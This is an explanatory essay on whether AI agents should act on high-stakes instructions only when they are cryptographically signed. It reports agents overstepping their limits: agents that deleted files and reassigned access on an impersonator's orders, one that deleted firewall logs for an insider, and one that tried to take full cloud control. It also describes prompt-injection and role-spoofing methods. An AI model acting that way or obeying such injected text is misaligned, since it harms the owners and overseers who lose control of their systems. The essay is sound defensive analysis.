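# Should AI agents refuse high-stakes instructions that are not cryptographically signed?

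## What a signed instruction proves

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as a payment system or a file store. Companies now let agents pay invoices, delete data and change access permissions. The agents receive their instructions as text, which is easy to forge. One proposed remedy, borrowed from computer security, is for agents to take high-stakes actions only on instructions with cryptographic provenance. High-stakes actions are those that could cause large losses or are hard to undo. Cryptographic provenance is proof, checkable with a key, that a particular key holder issued the instruction and that nobody has altered it since.

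Suppose a company's agent handles supplier invoices. It receives a message, apparently from the finance director, that a supplier has changed banks and that the £48,000 now due should go into the new account. The message may well be genuine, since suppliers do change banks. It may also come from a thief who has learned the names of the director and the supplier, and the agent can send the money in either case.

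### From a message to a payment

The model inside the agent cannot move money by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, which other software runs. The company lists the tools the model can request, each with a name and the arguments it takes. After reading the director's message, the model might request the payment tool with a payee, an account number and the sum of 48,000. The company's own program then calls the bank and returns the result to the model. Conventional software therefore always stands between the model's request and the bank. If that software checks every tool call and can block it, it is a gateway.

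The input side is much less orderly. The company's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), the user's messages, the emails and documents that tools fetch, and the model's own earlier reasoning all arrive as one stream of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Tags in the stream mark where each part came from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much effect those tags have. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they took a conversation about gardening and put all of it inside user tags. Style outweighed the tags. The probes gave the passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and only 2% of being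 user text.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in what an agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. Abdelnabi, Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that the attacker needs no access to the agent and can simply leave the text where an application will later retrieve it. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat. David C gives a more everyday example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed that with queries that keep the typed text separate from the commands the database executes. Language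 models have no such separation, and David C thinks there is a good chance they never will.

The thief therefore has at least two ways in. He can send an email under the director's name, or he can hide a sentence about new bank details in a PDF invoice that the agent will open. He can easily add more signs of authority, because a claim of authority inside untrusted content is "just more tokens", as Leong (2026) points out in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. Leong gave an agent's memory a record telling it to preserve the files in a directory and a forged notice ordering it to delete that directory. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro called the deletion tool in every trial. In a further test, all ten models acted on a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority, so the notice's official-looking header was not necessary.

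Those rates come from one wording of the attack and a system prompt that did not forbid deletion. With new wordings and a system prompt that granted read-only access and prohibited deletion, 15 models made the call in only 1.76% of trials. An invoice agent can't be protected in the same way, because its job is to pay suppliers and its system prompt can't simply forbid payments.

### How a signature works

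A digital signature lets a receiver check an instruction without judging how it sounds. The procedure below follows NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification.

The finance director first needs a key pair, two mathematically linked values. She keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key. When she signs the payment instruction, her software runs it through a hash function, which condenses a text of any length into a short digest of fixed length. Finding two different texts with the same digest is computationally infeasible, so a change to a single digit of the account number gives her away a different digest, and with it a failed check. The software then feeds the digest and the private key into the signing algorithm. Out comes the signature, a string of bits that travels with the instruction. In symbols, with m for the instruction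 and H for the hash function:

signature = Sign(private key, H(m))

The receiver hashes the instruction as it arrived and runs the matching check:

Verify(public key, H(m), signature) → valid or invalid

An attacker without the private key cannot feasibly produce a signature that passes verification, even after studying genuine messages signed with that key. The same logic applies to EdDSA, an approved family of algorithms that takes the whole message as input instead of its digest.

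Checking a signature proves only that it matches a certain public key, so the company also has to know whose key it is. NIST observes that anyone with a key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. Companies usually rely on a certificate, which is a statement signed by a trusted body that a public key belongs to a particular person. The director could also give the company her public key directly. Either way, the company must protect its record of public keys from tampering, because a thief who replaced the director's public key with his own could sign instructions in her name without stealing her private key.

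A failed check shows only that the signature does not verify for that data under that key. NIST warns against inferring anything from this about whether the data is correct. A forged instruction and a genuine one that a mail system reformatted in transit will fail the check in the same way. The organisation's own policy determines what happens next.

A message authentication code resembles a signature but uses one secret key, which the sender and the receiver share. The sender computes a code, or tag, from the key and the message. The receiver computes it again and compares. In the widely used version that Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, specify for NIST, the tag is

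HMAC(K, M) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) || H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) || M))

where K₀ is the secret key K after padding or hashing to a fixed length, ipad and opad are two constant bit patterns, ⊕ combines strings bit by bit and || joins them end to end. In words: hash the key with the message, then hash the key with the result.

Because a message authentication code uses a single key, anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If the gateway holds the director's shared key to check her instructions, then the gateway, or an intruder who has broken into it, can issue instructions in her name. If she later denies having ordered the £48,000 payment, the tag will not prove to a bank or a court that she did, because the company's own systems could have produced it. Sönmez Turan and Brandão note that the assurance a tag gives does not transfer to third parties, whereas a signature's does. A message authentication code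 is good enough between two parts of one system that nobody will ever need to tell apart, but a signature is better for an order from a named person that moves money.

### Four questions about the £48,000

Suppose the instruction carries a signature that verifies under the director's public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, this gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The company still has to find out whether the director is authorized to order this payment and whether she meant to order it.

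A valid signature shows that the director issued the instruction and that nobody has altered it since, provided that only she can use her private key. The check itself shows only that the key was used. It could have been used by malware on her laptop, an assistant who knows her PIN, or the technician who generated the key and kept a copy. The worst place to keep the key is anywhere the agent can reach, because the thief could then plant a sentence that gets the agent to sign the thief's order and then obey it.

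A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer had the authority to give the instruction. The company may let the director approve payments only up to £25,000 on her own, or require the purchasing department to confirm any change of bank details. Her signature on the £48,000 order would then be valid, but the payment would still be forbidden. To catch this, the company has to keep a record of who may order what and compare each instruction with it. Even then, someone without authority can trick a party who has it into using it, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

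A valid signature also does not prove what the director meant. She may have signed because the thief phoned her, posing as the supplier. She may have pressed "approve" on a screen that displayed the old account number while her device signed the new one. Or she may have meant the order when she gave it in March, but somebody presented the same signed instruction again in April, which is called replay. The signature is valid in all three cases. A company that adopts signatures makes its agent much harder to fool with a forged message, but gives thieves a stronger reason to target the people who sign.

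### What "refuse" can mean

People who propose that an agent should refuse unsigned instructions may mean any of three things. If the instruction is to make a payment, the model may decline, replying that it will not pay and issuing no payment request. Alternatively, the model may issue the request and the gateway software may block it. Or the system may prepare the payment and hold it until someone confirms it.

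A refusal by the model and a block by the gateway look the same to the supplier, since no money arrives, but they fail differently. Leong's results suggest that a model that refuses a request may later comply with the same request in other words. Rewording doesn't affect a gateway that requires a valid signature, but the gateway enforces only the rules somebody wrote, on the calls that pass through it. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a grading program that contacts the university's course system directly. Because that is not a tool call, the permission rules around the agent don't apply to it. The same gap exists at a company whose invoice software has its own connection to the bank. Leong also distinguishes an earlier kind of block, in which software rejects an unsigned record before the model reads it.

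Holding an action works only if there is someone to ask. According to the same slides, unattended systems have nobody, so any action held during a 2 a.m. payment run stays blocked until the office opens. Frequent holds are also a problem during the day. Anthropic trains its models to pause in ambiguous situations rather than assume, but acknowledges that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

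### Three positions

Supporters of signatures start from the fact that a model often cannot tell where an instruction came from. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) imagine an agent that finds the sentence "Verify system integrity by locating authentication credentials" while analysing documents. The same words could be a legitimate step in the work or an attacker's insertion. Their design signs every prompt, not only those for high-stakes actions. Each prompt that the agent derives from an earlier one carries the earlier prompt's signature and a copy of the original request, and can have fewer permissions than the earlier one but not more. A deterministic check runs before any tool does. The agent signs derived prompts with its own key, so human authority has to come from the original request. Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system caught every attack in their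 tests, across six categories, with no false alarms. However, they chose the attacks themselves, and they built the system on the platform of MACAW Security, where Rajagopalan works.

Others would provide this protection through access rules and by tracking where data came from, without signing instructions. David C favours safeguards outside the model, and repeats the principle that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that has opened a stranger's email would then have no payment tool to misuse. *PROVISO* (2026) is finer-grained. It gives authority only to the user's initial request, and allows a tool call only if the action and its important details are still justified after all untrusted instructions are removed. If a clerk has asked the agent to pay this month's approved invoices, and the new account number appears only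 in the email, the £48,000 payment is blocked without the need for a signature. The method has two weaknesses. It trusts the initial request, so a thief who has logged in as the clerk passes the check. The check also relies partly on a language model that assesses the evidence, and a trained component that turns its findings into "allow" or "block".

The remaining position relies on the model's judgement. OpenAI gives every instruction an authority level under its Chain of Command and expects the model to apply the ranking. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells the model to treat instructions inside emails and documents as information, and to be wary of unverified claims to speak for someone more senior. It allows less wariness when such a message asks for more caution. On that view, the agent should not pay £48,000 just because an email told it to, but it could reasonably act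 on an unsigned request to suspend payments to the supplier. This approach needs no keys and adds little delay, but the model must distinguish the email's words from other text. Ye and colleagues found that models often fail to do this. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the model confused the roles least and 70% where it confused them most.

A company can combine all three, and Rajagopalan and Rao themselves treat better-behaved models as an addition to their checks. People disagree about which one must still work when the others fail.

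## Find out which attacks the rule would stop

A company considering whether to require signatures should first list the attacks it expects and work out whether each attacker could still present a valid signature. The check detects only a mismatch between the instruction, the signature and the supposed sender's public key, so a correctly signed payment can still pass even if it would look odd to an accountant.

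Suppose the company with the invoice agent now requires the finance director's signature on every payment order.

| What the attacker does | Does the signature verify? |
|---|---|
| Writes to the agent under the director's name | No, because he has no signature from her key |
| Intercepts her signed order and changes the account number | No, because the text no longer matches the signature |
| Signs an order with his own key and puts her name on it | No, because her public key does not fit |
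| Hides false bank details in an invoice that she has told the agent to pay | Yes, if her order did not state the account |
| Is the director herself, paying a firm she secretly owns | Yes |
| Signs with a stolen copy of her private key | Yes |

The rule would stop some prompt injections but not others. If a hidden sentence in a PDF tells the agent to make an extra payment, the gateway blocks the payment because nobody signed for it. But if the director signed an order to "pay the attached invoices", and the hidden sentence changes where one of those payments goes, her signature still covers the order. The more details a signed order leaves for the agent to fill in, the more injections will get through. The rule also doesn't stop injected actions that need no signature, such as emailing the supplier list to a stranger. Leong's test results were similar. A monitor outside the model rejected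 all 750 forged, tampered, replayed or unsigned records, but a deputy with a valid token still caused deletions within the token's scope in 31 of 42 trials.

### An agent that went by the display name

Impersonating an agent's owner can take very little skill. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, files and a command line. Each agent had an owner, and most conversation took place on Discord, a chat service. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them.

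In the eighth case study, a researcher with no authority over an agent named Ash kept asking it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Changing a display name doesn't change the account's user ID, so Ash detected that the ID didn't match Chris's and refused again.

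Still using the name Chris, the researcher opened a new private channel. There, Ash could not see the earlier conversation or warnings, and it relied on the display name and the tone of the messages to identify the sender. It agreed to shut down and, on further orders, deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of people. It also took a new name and reassigned administrative access.

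A signature rule would have applied to both the deletion and the change of access, and the researcher did not have Chris's signing key. The check would also have needed to cover the command line, because Ash could delete files from there without any special tool.

Shapira and colleagues first propose adding the owner's user ID to the agent's standing instructions, alongside the display name, so that the agent can compare IDs in any channel. This is much simpler than using signatures. They point out that it works only on Discord, and that an agent working across many services may not find a stable ID on all of them. They conclude more broadly that an agent that relies on presented identity, without cryptographic or multi-factor authentication, remains vulnerable to anyone who starts a new session. But if a company's agent takes orders through a single chat service, IDs may be enough to stop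 someone from impersonating the owner by changing a display name.

Checking an account's ID doesn't help if someone else has taken over the account. In another case, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. The agents correctly rejected the story, but they checked it by messaging Andy's Discord account, where he replied that it was still him. A thief who controlled the account would have given the same answer. With a private key stored outside Discord, the real Andy could have proved who he was even after losing the account.

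This evidence shows that the vulnerability exists, but not how often attackers would succeed. *Agents of Chaos* is a set of case studies without success rates. Several researchers in the study tried and failed to spoof the owner's identity before one of them found the private-channel route, and one agent refused more than 14 variations on fake administrator tags and configuration commands. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports higher success in more systematic tests. Text planted in tool results passed as the user's own message over 95% of the time with several current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4.

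A signature rule would cover only some of the other cases. Agents ran file commands for people who neither owned them nor claimed to, as long as the request did not look harmful. The rule would stop these people whenever they asked for a deletion. It would not have stopped a researcher who used the Chris disguise again to make Ash email a false and defamatory emergency warning to its contacts, because the rule covers only payments, deletions and permission changes.

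In another case, Ash and a researcher who was not its owner wrote a "constitution" for the Discord server, and Ash kept a link to it. The researcher could edit the document at any time, and later added a list of banned members. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server. A signature on the document would have exposed the later edits only if Ash accepted only its owner's key. Otherwise, the researcher could have signed the new version.

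Agents that delegate work to other agents can also trust a name too much. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,890 tasks across 16 agent systems, in which a task can change the identity a subagent displays without changing the model behind it. The displayed identity influenced which subagents were trusted to check the work and which could change it, and a risky subagent could keep its authority even after other evidence contradicted it. Hiding the identity cues helped most consistently. Signatures would expose a false identity, but agents could still place too much trust in a genuine one.

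### What impersonation already costs

People fall for instructions from impersonators too. In business email compromise, a thief poses as a manager, supplier or lawyer, often from a hacked mailbox, and asks for a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. That was up from 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in 2024. Only investment fraud cost victims more in 2025.

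One of the victims was a city government office in Oregon, which sent over $6 million to a fraudulent account. Its bank could recall the money because a house buyer in Missouri had fallen for a similar email a month earlier, and the FBI had already had the same account frozen. Most companies can't count on such luck. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team froze 58% of the money it tried to freeze, across all the types of fraud it handled.

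These figures count reported losses, not attempts, so they do not give a success rate. They also overstate how much the finance director's signature would save, because they include losses to thieves who pose as suppliers and could get her to sign a valid order to the wrong account. The FBI's total does not separate these losses from those caused by fake managers. To catch fake suppliers, the company would need the supplier's signature on the new account details, or would have to confirm them by calling the supplier on a number it already had.

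Most of these thieves apparently don't use AI. Only 135 of the complaints mentioned it, with losses of $30.3 million, about 1% of the total. The true share may be higher, because some victims may not have noticed that AI was used.

AI can, however, defeat checks that used to be fairly reliable, such as seeing the person who gives the order. In early 2024, an employee at the engineering firm Arup's Hong Kong office joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He put aside his initial suspicions and sent the thieves HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transactions, according to Fortune (2024). Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that the money was gone by the time the police received a report on 29 January.

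Arup confirmed that the thieves had used fake voices and images, and said that none of its internal systems had been compromised, according to MyJoyOnline. So the thieves could imitate the chief financial officer's face and voice, but there is no sign that they had access to anything he might have signed with. Requiring his signature on each transfer would probably have stopped them. Requiring only the employee's signature probably would not have, because the employee had been deceived and would have signed all 15 transfers.

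Requiring the chairman's signature would probably not have stopped the fraud at the Italian private bank Fideuram. He believed a fake request and told his finance department to arrange the transfers, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026).

### Eight more attacks out of 1,093

In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much signatures would add for a company that already has sensible access rules. They added protections to a prototype gateway one layer at a time. They generated 2,000 synthetic requests, of which 1,093 were attacks from eight families, including prompt injection, data theft and compromised credentials. Of the rest, 555 were requests the gateway should allow. The requests were structured records with fields such as role, tool and risk score, and the test didn't involve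 a language model.

| Protections in place | Attacks stopped, of 1,093 | Legitimate requests refused, of 555 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions by role | 737 | 0 |
| Also keeping each customer's data separate | 790 | 0 |
| Also policy rules and a risk limit | 815 | 26 |
| Also signed credentials | 823 | 26 |

The signed credential check stopped eight attacks that had passed every other check. These requests had an ordinary role, tool and trust score, but six carried a credential signed with the attacker's key and two carried a valid credential taken from another request. Across ten sets of generated requests, the credential check increased the share of stopped attacks by 0.8 ± 0.3 percentage points.

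That looks like a poor return, but the number depends heavily on the mix of attacks. It is the product of two shares:

gain from signatures = (share of attacks that use false credentials) × (share of those that the other rules miss)

In the main test, this was 101/1,093 × 8/101, or about 0.7%. Ali and colleagues set the first share by choosing how many attacks of each family to generate, and they did not base the mix on attacks seen in practice. The second share was low because most requests with false credentials also asked for privileged tools or had low trust scores, so the policy rules caught them first. The signature check alone would have rejected all 101.

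A competent thief would ask for a routine supplier payment rather than a tool that the director never uses. If half of the attacks on a company used false credentials, and its other rules missed half of those, signatures would stop another 25% of all attacks. A company can roughly estimate its own figure from past incidents and attempted frauds.

The test may also understate the value of signatures because Ali and colleagues assumed that the role and customer named in each request were genuine, even in the configurations without signatures. The policy rules rely on those fields, and in the proposed design a signed credential protects them from tampering. In a real system without that protection, an attacker could claim to be an administrator and get past rules that worked well in the test. However, Ali and colleagues did not test stolen keys or dishonest insiders, which signatures would not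 stop. They acknowledge that the small increment does not measure the overall value of cryptography.

Prompt injection did much better against the prototype. Of 206 such attacks, 96 succeeded (46.6%), and adding signed credentials made no difference to any of them. These requests had permitted tools and valid credentials, and the only warning sign was a high risk score. The gateway calculated the score as

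R = 0.35 × prompt risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × compliance risk + 20 × (1 − trust)

and refused requests that scored above 75. The three risks run from 0 to 100 and trust from 0 to 1, so even the highest possible prompt risk contributed only 35 points. Lowering the limit to 60 stopped 92 more attacks across all the families, but it raised the share of legitimate requests refused from 4.7% to 18.6%. The 46.6% therefore says more about this scoring system than about how often injections succeed in practice.

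The result also doesn't apply to a rule that requires signed instructions, because the prototype's credential covered the request's identifier, the role and the customer, but not the action or the resource. A hijacked agent could therefore attach a valid credential to the thief's payment. If the gateway required the director's signature over the payee and the amount, the injected payment would have no valid signature. Ali and colleagues did not test that stricter requirement. Their prototype would also have accepted an exact copy of an earlier valid request, because it kept no record of identifiers already used.

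Signing added little delay in their tests. Checking a signature took about 0.067 milliseconds and making one took about 0.023, on a single Apple computer and without network delays. Signatures caused none of the 26 false refusals, which all came from the policy rules and the risk limit. But the generated requests didn't include cases where someone had left their security key at home or forgotten to sign. In a company, those cases and the wait for a person to approve each order will matter far more than the time spent computing signatures.

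### What simpler rules stop without signatures

Ali and colleagues also tested two rules that need no signatures on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants malicious instructions in the data they read. The first rule let an agent send money, messages or invitations only to destinations the user had named or that were already in the organisation's directory. The second allowed risky actions, such as deletions and password changes, only if the user's request contained a matching word.

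The rules blocked 523 of 588 harmful goals, or 88.9%, and left 91 of 97 legitimate tasks unaffected. In the banking tasks, they blocked 143 of 144 harmful goals. They did worse when the harm was in the content rather than the destination, as when an injected instruction told the agent to send a phishing link to a real colleague. Five of the six tasks they disrupted involved inviting someone whose email address the agent had found on a web page. In the sixth, the user asked to change a scheduled payment but worded the request in an unexpected way.

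Ali and colleagues got these results by replaying the benchmark's reference actions through the gateway, as if the agent had obeyed every injection. They did not run a live model, which might have ignored some injections or found a way round a refusal. They could not judge another 361 combinations of task and attack with this method.

The banking result gives a company mainly worried about hidden instructions in invoices a good reason to restrict destinations before buying signing devices. But the destination rule, like *PROVISO*, treats the user's request as genuine, so a thief who writes to the agent posing as the finance director can name his own account.

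He might also try to get his account into the directory. Ali and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent could learn from a refusal that a destination isn't in the directory, and then have it added. A company that relies on a directory therefore has to guard new entries as carefully as payments.

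## Choose the actions that need a signature

An invoice agent may take hundreds of actions a day, and every signature takes up someone's time, so a company has to decide which actions should require one. It can start by comparing the loss a signature is likely to prevent with the time needed to get one.

### When a signature pays for itself

On this approach, an action needs a signature when

p · s · L > c + f · D

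On the left, p is the chance that the instruction is fraudulent, s is the share of frauds that a signature stops, and L is the loss if the fraud succeeds. On the right, c is the cost of signing, f is the false-refusal rate (the share of legitimate instructions that the check blocks), and D is the cost of each false refusal.

Frauds that would be caught by the company's other controls, such as a directory of permitted accounts, don't count towards p. L should leave out any money the bank would probably recover.

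Here is an example with invented figures. Signing takes two minutes of the finance director's time, so c = £1.50. The check wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate instructions, and each of these costs £40 in staff time and late fees. The right side is then £1.50 + 0.02 × £40 = £2.30. Suppose signatures stop 60% of frauds, and the rest involve stolen keys or signers who are dishonest or deceived. The smallest loss that justifies a signature is

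L = £2.30 / (0.6 × p)

If 1 instruction in 20,000 is fraudulent, this comes to about £77,000. If 1 in 2,000 is, it comes to about £7,700.

The £48,000 invoice falls between the two. If the money is going to the supplier's usual account and the chance of fraud is 1 in 20,000, a signature saves £1.44 on average and costs £2.30. An emailed change of bank details makes fraud much more likely. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, a signature on the same payment saves £14.40 on average. The company should therefore consider where the money is going as well as the amount.

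The hardest number to estimate is p. A company that has found three frauds in 60,000 instructions would put it at 1 in 20,000, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be twice or half that. If thieves learn that payments above £7,700 need a signature, they will ask for £7,000, and p will rise just below the threshold.

The formula also uses averages, so it counts a tiny chance of ruin the same as a small regular expense. A company should pick an amount it could not afford to lose and require a signature for anything above it, however unlikely fraud seems.

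### Payments, deletions and permission changes

A limit on each payment is easy to get around. With a threshold of £7,700, a thief can collect the £48,000 in seven unsigned payments of just under £6,900. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) lists this kind of splitting among attacks on approval systems. The remedy is to limit totals as well. The gateway adds up the unsigned payments to each payee, and to all payees together, over a period such as the past 30 days, and requires a signature for any payment that would take either total over its limit. A thief can then take no more than the overall limit in unsigned payments in any 30 days, provided that payments from every agent and payment tool count towards the same total.

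With deletions, the loss depends mainly on whether the company can get the data back. Roughly,

L = R + q · V

where R is the cost of restoring the data, q is the chance that restoring it fails, and V is the cost of losing it for good. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a customer database would cost £500 to restore and £200,000 to lose. If the company practises restoring it and expects to fail 1 time in 100, L is £2,500, which is below both thresholds. If nobody has ever tested the backups and the chance of failure is 30%, L is £60,500. A signature is then worthwhile at a fraud rate of 1 in 2,000. Testing the backups may be a better investment than signing the deletions, because it also protects against honest mistakes.

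This works only if the agent can't delete the backups too. Deleting a backup should always need a signature. So should deleting logs, even if they have no other use, because they show what else an intruder has done. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of an insider who asks an agent to install a security patch on all devices and clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't allowed to delete the logs, but the agent is, and it deletes them.

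Permission changes are the easiest to underestimate. Giving a contractor access to the supplier directory loses no money on the day, but somebody could misuse that access before anyone notices. If a thief could use it to redirect a £200,000 payment run, a signature would save £6 on average even at a fraud rate of 1 in 20,000, well above its cost of £2.30. Some permission changes also remove later checks. A thief who can register a new public key, raise the director's limit or exempt a tool from the gateway will not need to forge anything afterwards. All of these changes should need a signature, as should any change to the signature threshold.

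The agent may also grant more access than anyone asked for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which someone asked the company's programming agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. An automated check stopped it. Because the request was harmless, a rule that exempted "small" permission changes would have to apply to the change the agent was about to make rather than to the request.

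Most companies change permissions much less often than they pay invoices, so requiring a signature for every permission change adds few requests. An exception might be made for temporarily suspending an account that someone may have stolen, because the thief could do more damage while the agent waits for a signature. That exception shouldn't cover the accounts of people who approve payments or watch for fraud.

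### What goes wrong when people use keys

Ali and colleagues found that computing a signature takes a fraction of a millisecond, so c and D consist almost entirely of people's time. The amount of time depends on how well people handle keys.

Some of the best-known evidence on whether people can use keys comes from email encryption, which uses the same kind of key pair as signing. In 1999, Whitten and Tygar found that most people in their study could not send an encrypted email with PGP. *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) tested Mailvelope, a newer tool that works inside ordinary webmail. Only one of ten pairs of students managed to exchange encrypted messages about a tax return. That pair took 45 minutes, and one of the two had already learned how public keys work.

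Seven of the ten pairs encrypted a message with the sender's own public key, so the recipient could not read it. One participant got so stuck that he sent his friend his private key and its password. This got the information across, but in a company that used signatures, it would also have let the friend give orders in his name.

The participants were untrained beginners, and a finance director with a hardware key and a help desk should do much better. The study is more useful as a warning about workarounds than as an estimate of f. For example, a director about to go on holiday may well leave her key and PIN with an assistant.

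Programmers have more practice, but they make mistakes too. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examined signatures on software published for download. In 2023, developers signed 97.1% of the files on Maven Central, a library of Java software that requires signatures. They signed less than 2% on the other three sites, which did not require them. News of major cyberattacks had no visible effect on how often people signed. A company that encourages its managers to sign but doesn't require it should therefore expect few signatures.

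Many of the signatures were also invalid, including about a quarter of those on Maven Central, half on PyPI (Python software) and three quarters on Hugging Face (AI models). On Maven Central and PyPI, over 99% of the failures involved the public key, which had often expired or gone missing. Only Docker Hub had no invalid signatures, and its signing tool prevents users from uploading them.

The Maven figure is too high for a payment system, because Schorlemmer and colleagues counted a signature as failed if its key had expired by the time they checked, even if the key was valid when the developer signed. A gateway would check the signature within seconds. Excluding expired keys, about 12% of Maven signatures still failed. If f were 12% in the invented example, the cost of requiring a signature would rise from £2.30 to £6.30, and the threshold would rise from £7,700 to £21,000. Good signing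 tools can therefore make it worthwhile to require signatures for many more actions.

Newer systems spare people from managing keys. The signer logs in with a company account and receives a short-lived certificate. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) covers about 3,900 online discussions of problems with five such systems. The complaints were often about command-line tools, setting the rules for who may sign, and checking signatures. Counts of complaints don't show how often signing failed, but they do suggest that much of the work moves from the director to the IT department. That is probably a good trade for a company with few signers.

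Some organisations sign software but never verify the signatures. In *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024), practitioners complained most often about managing keys, but several also named unverified signatures as a main problem. Without verification, s in the formula is zero, but the company still incurs c.

### When approval becomes a habit

So far, s has been fixed, but in practice it can fall as requests increase, depending on who writes the order.

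If the director writes and signs each payment order herself, a forged email to the agent never reaches her, so it doesn't matter how tired she is. But many companies will want the agent to read the email, prepare the payment and ask her to sign it. The forged request then appears on her screen among the genuine ones, and the signature stops the fraud only if she notices the forgery.

Programmers who use AI agents already face this situation, because many agents ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic, users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, so they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to read. Interviews and surveys can't establish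 why users approve requests either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research firm. It replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

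If the director did no better, the invented £7,700 threshold would rise to about £27,000 when she was fresh and £92,000 when she was tired. The comparison is rough, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Some of the decline may also reflect the kind of person who reaches the fiftieth request quickly. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because it was explaining why it would replace most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue was only part of the problem.

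Unclear approval requests may also be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

Asking for more signatures can lose a company money if it tires the person signing. Suppose the director signs ten payments of £100,000 a day, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of fraud. Without signatures, these frauds would cost £500 a day on average. If she catches 60% of them, she saves £300. The company then requires her signature on another 40 daily payments of £10,000, with the same chance of fraud. Each extra signature seems worthwhile on its own, because it costs £2.30 and would save £3 if she still caught 60% of frauds.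 The expected fraud across all 50 payments is £700 a day. But if the extra requests make her less careful and she now catches only 40%, she saves £280. The company pays for five times as many signatures and loses £20 a day more to fraud.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect for an agent whose riskier actions go to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ requests is

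r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then gets 2 percentage points worse with each one, and levels off at 20% from the 65th. Turan applied this to 125 deliberately difficult actions. When the reviewer saw all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%, even though some dangerous actions now went ahead without review.

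Attackers could exploit the same weakness by flooding the reviewer. In another simulation, 88% of routine actions went to the reviewer, and an attacker who first sent 50 harmless actions got a malicious one approved 40% of the time. When only 26% of routine actions went to the reviewer, the attack did not work until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions. Turan says that no people took part and that the result follows from the assumed decline. The simulation shows how fatigue could make wider coverage harmful, but a company would need to find out how quickly its own approvers tire.

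*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the person overseeing it notices. A company could test the director in a similar way by occasionally sending her a false payment request, recording whether she signs, and cancelling the request if she does. It could then measure s for forged requests on both busy and quiet days.

### Standing approvals

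A company can answer the objection about fatigue by asking for fewer signatures that each cover more. For example, the director could sign one standing approval for payments of up to £5,000 a month to each of 40 named suppliers, at the accounts on file, until the end of the year. The agent can then pay invoices within these limits without asking. If that covers 380 of 400 monthly payments, the director only has to review the 20 unusual ones.

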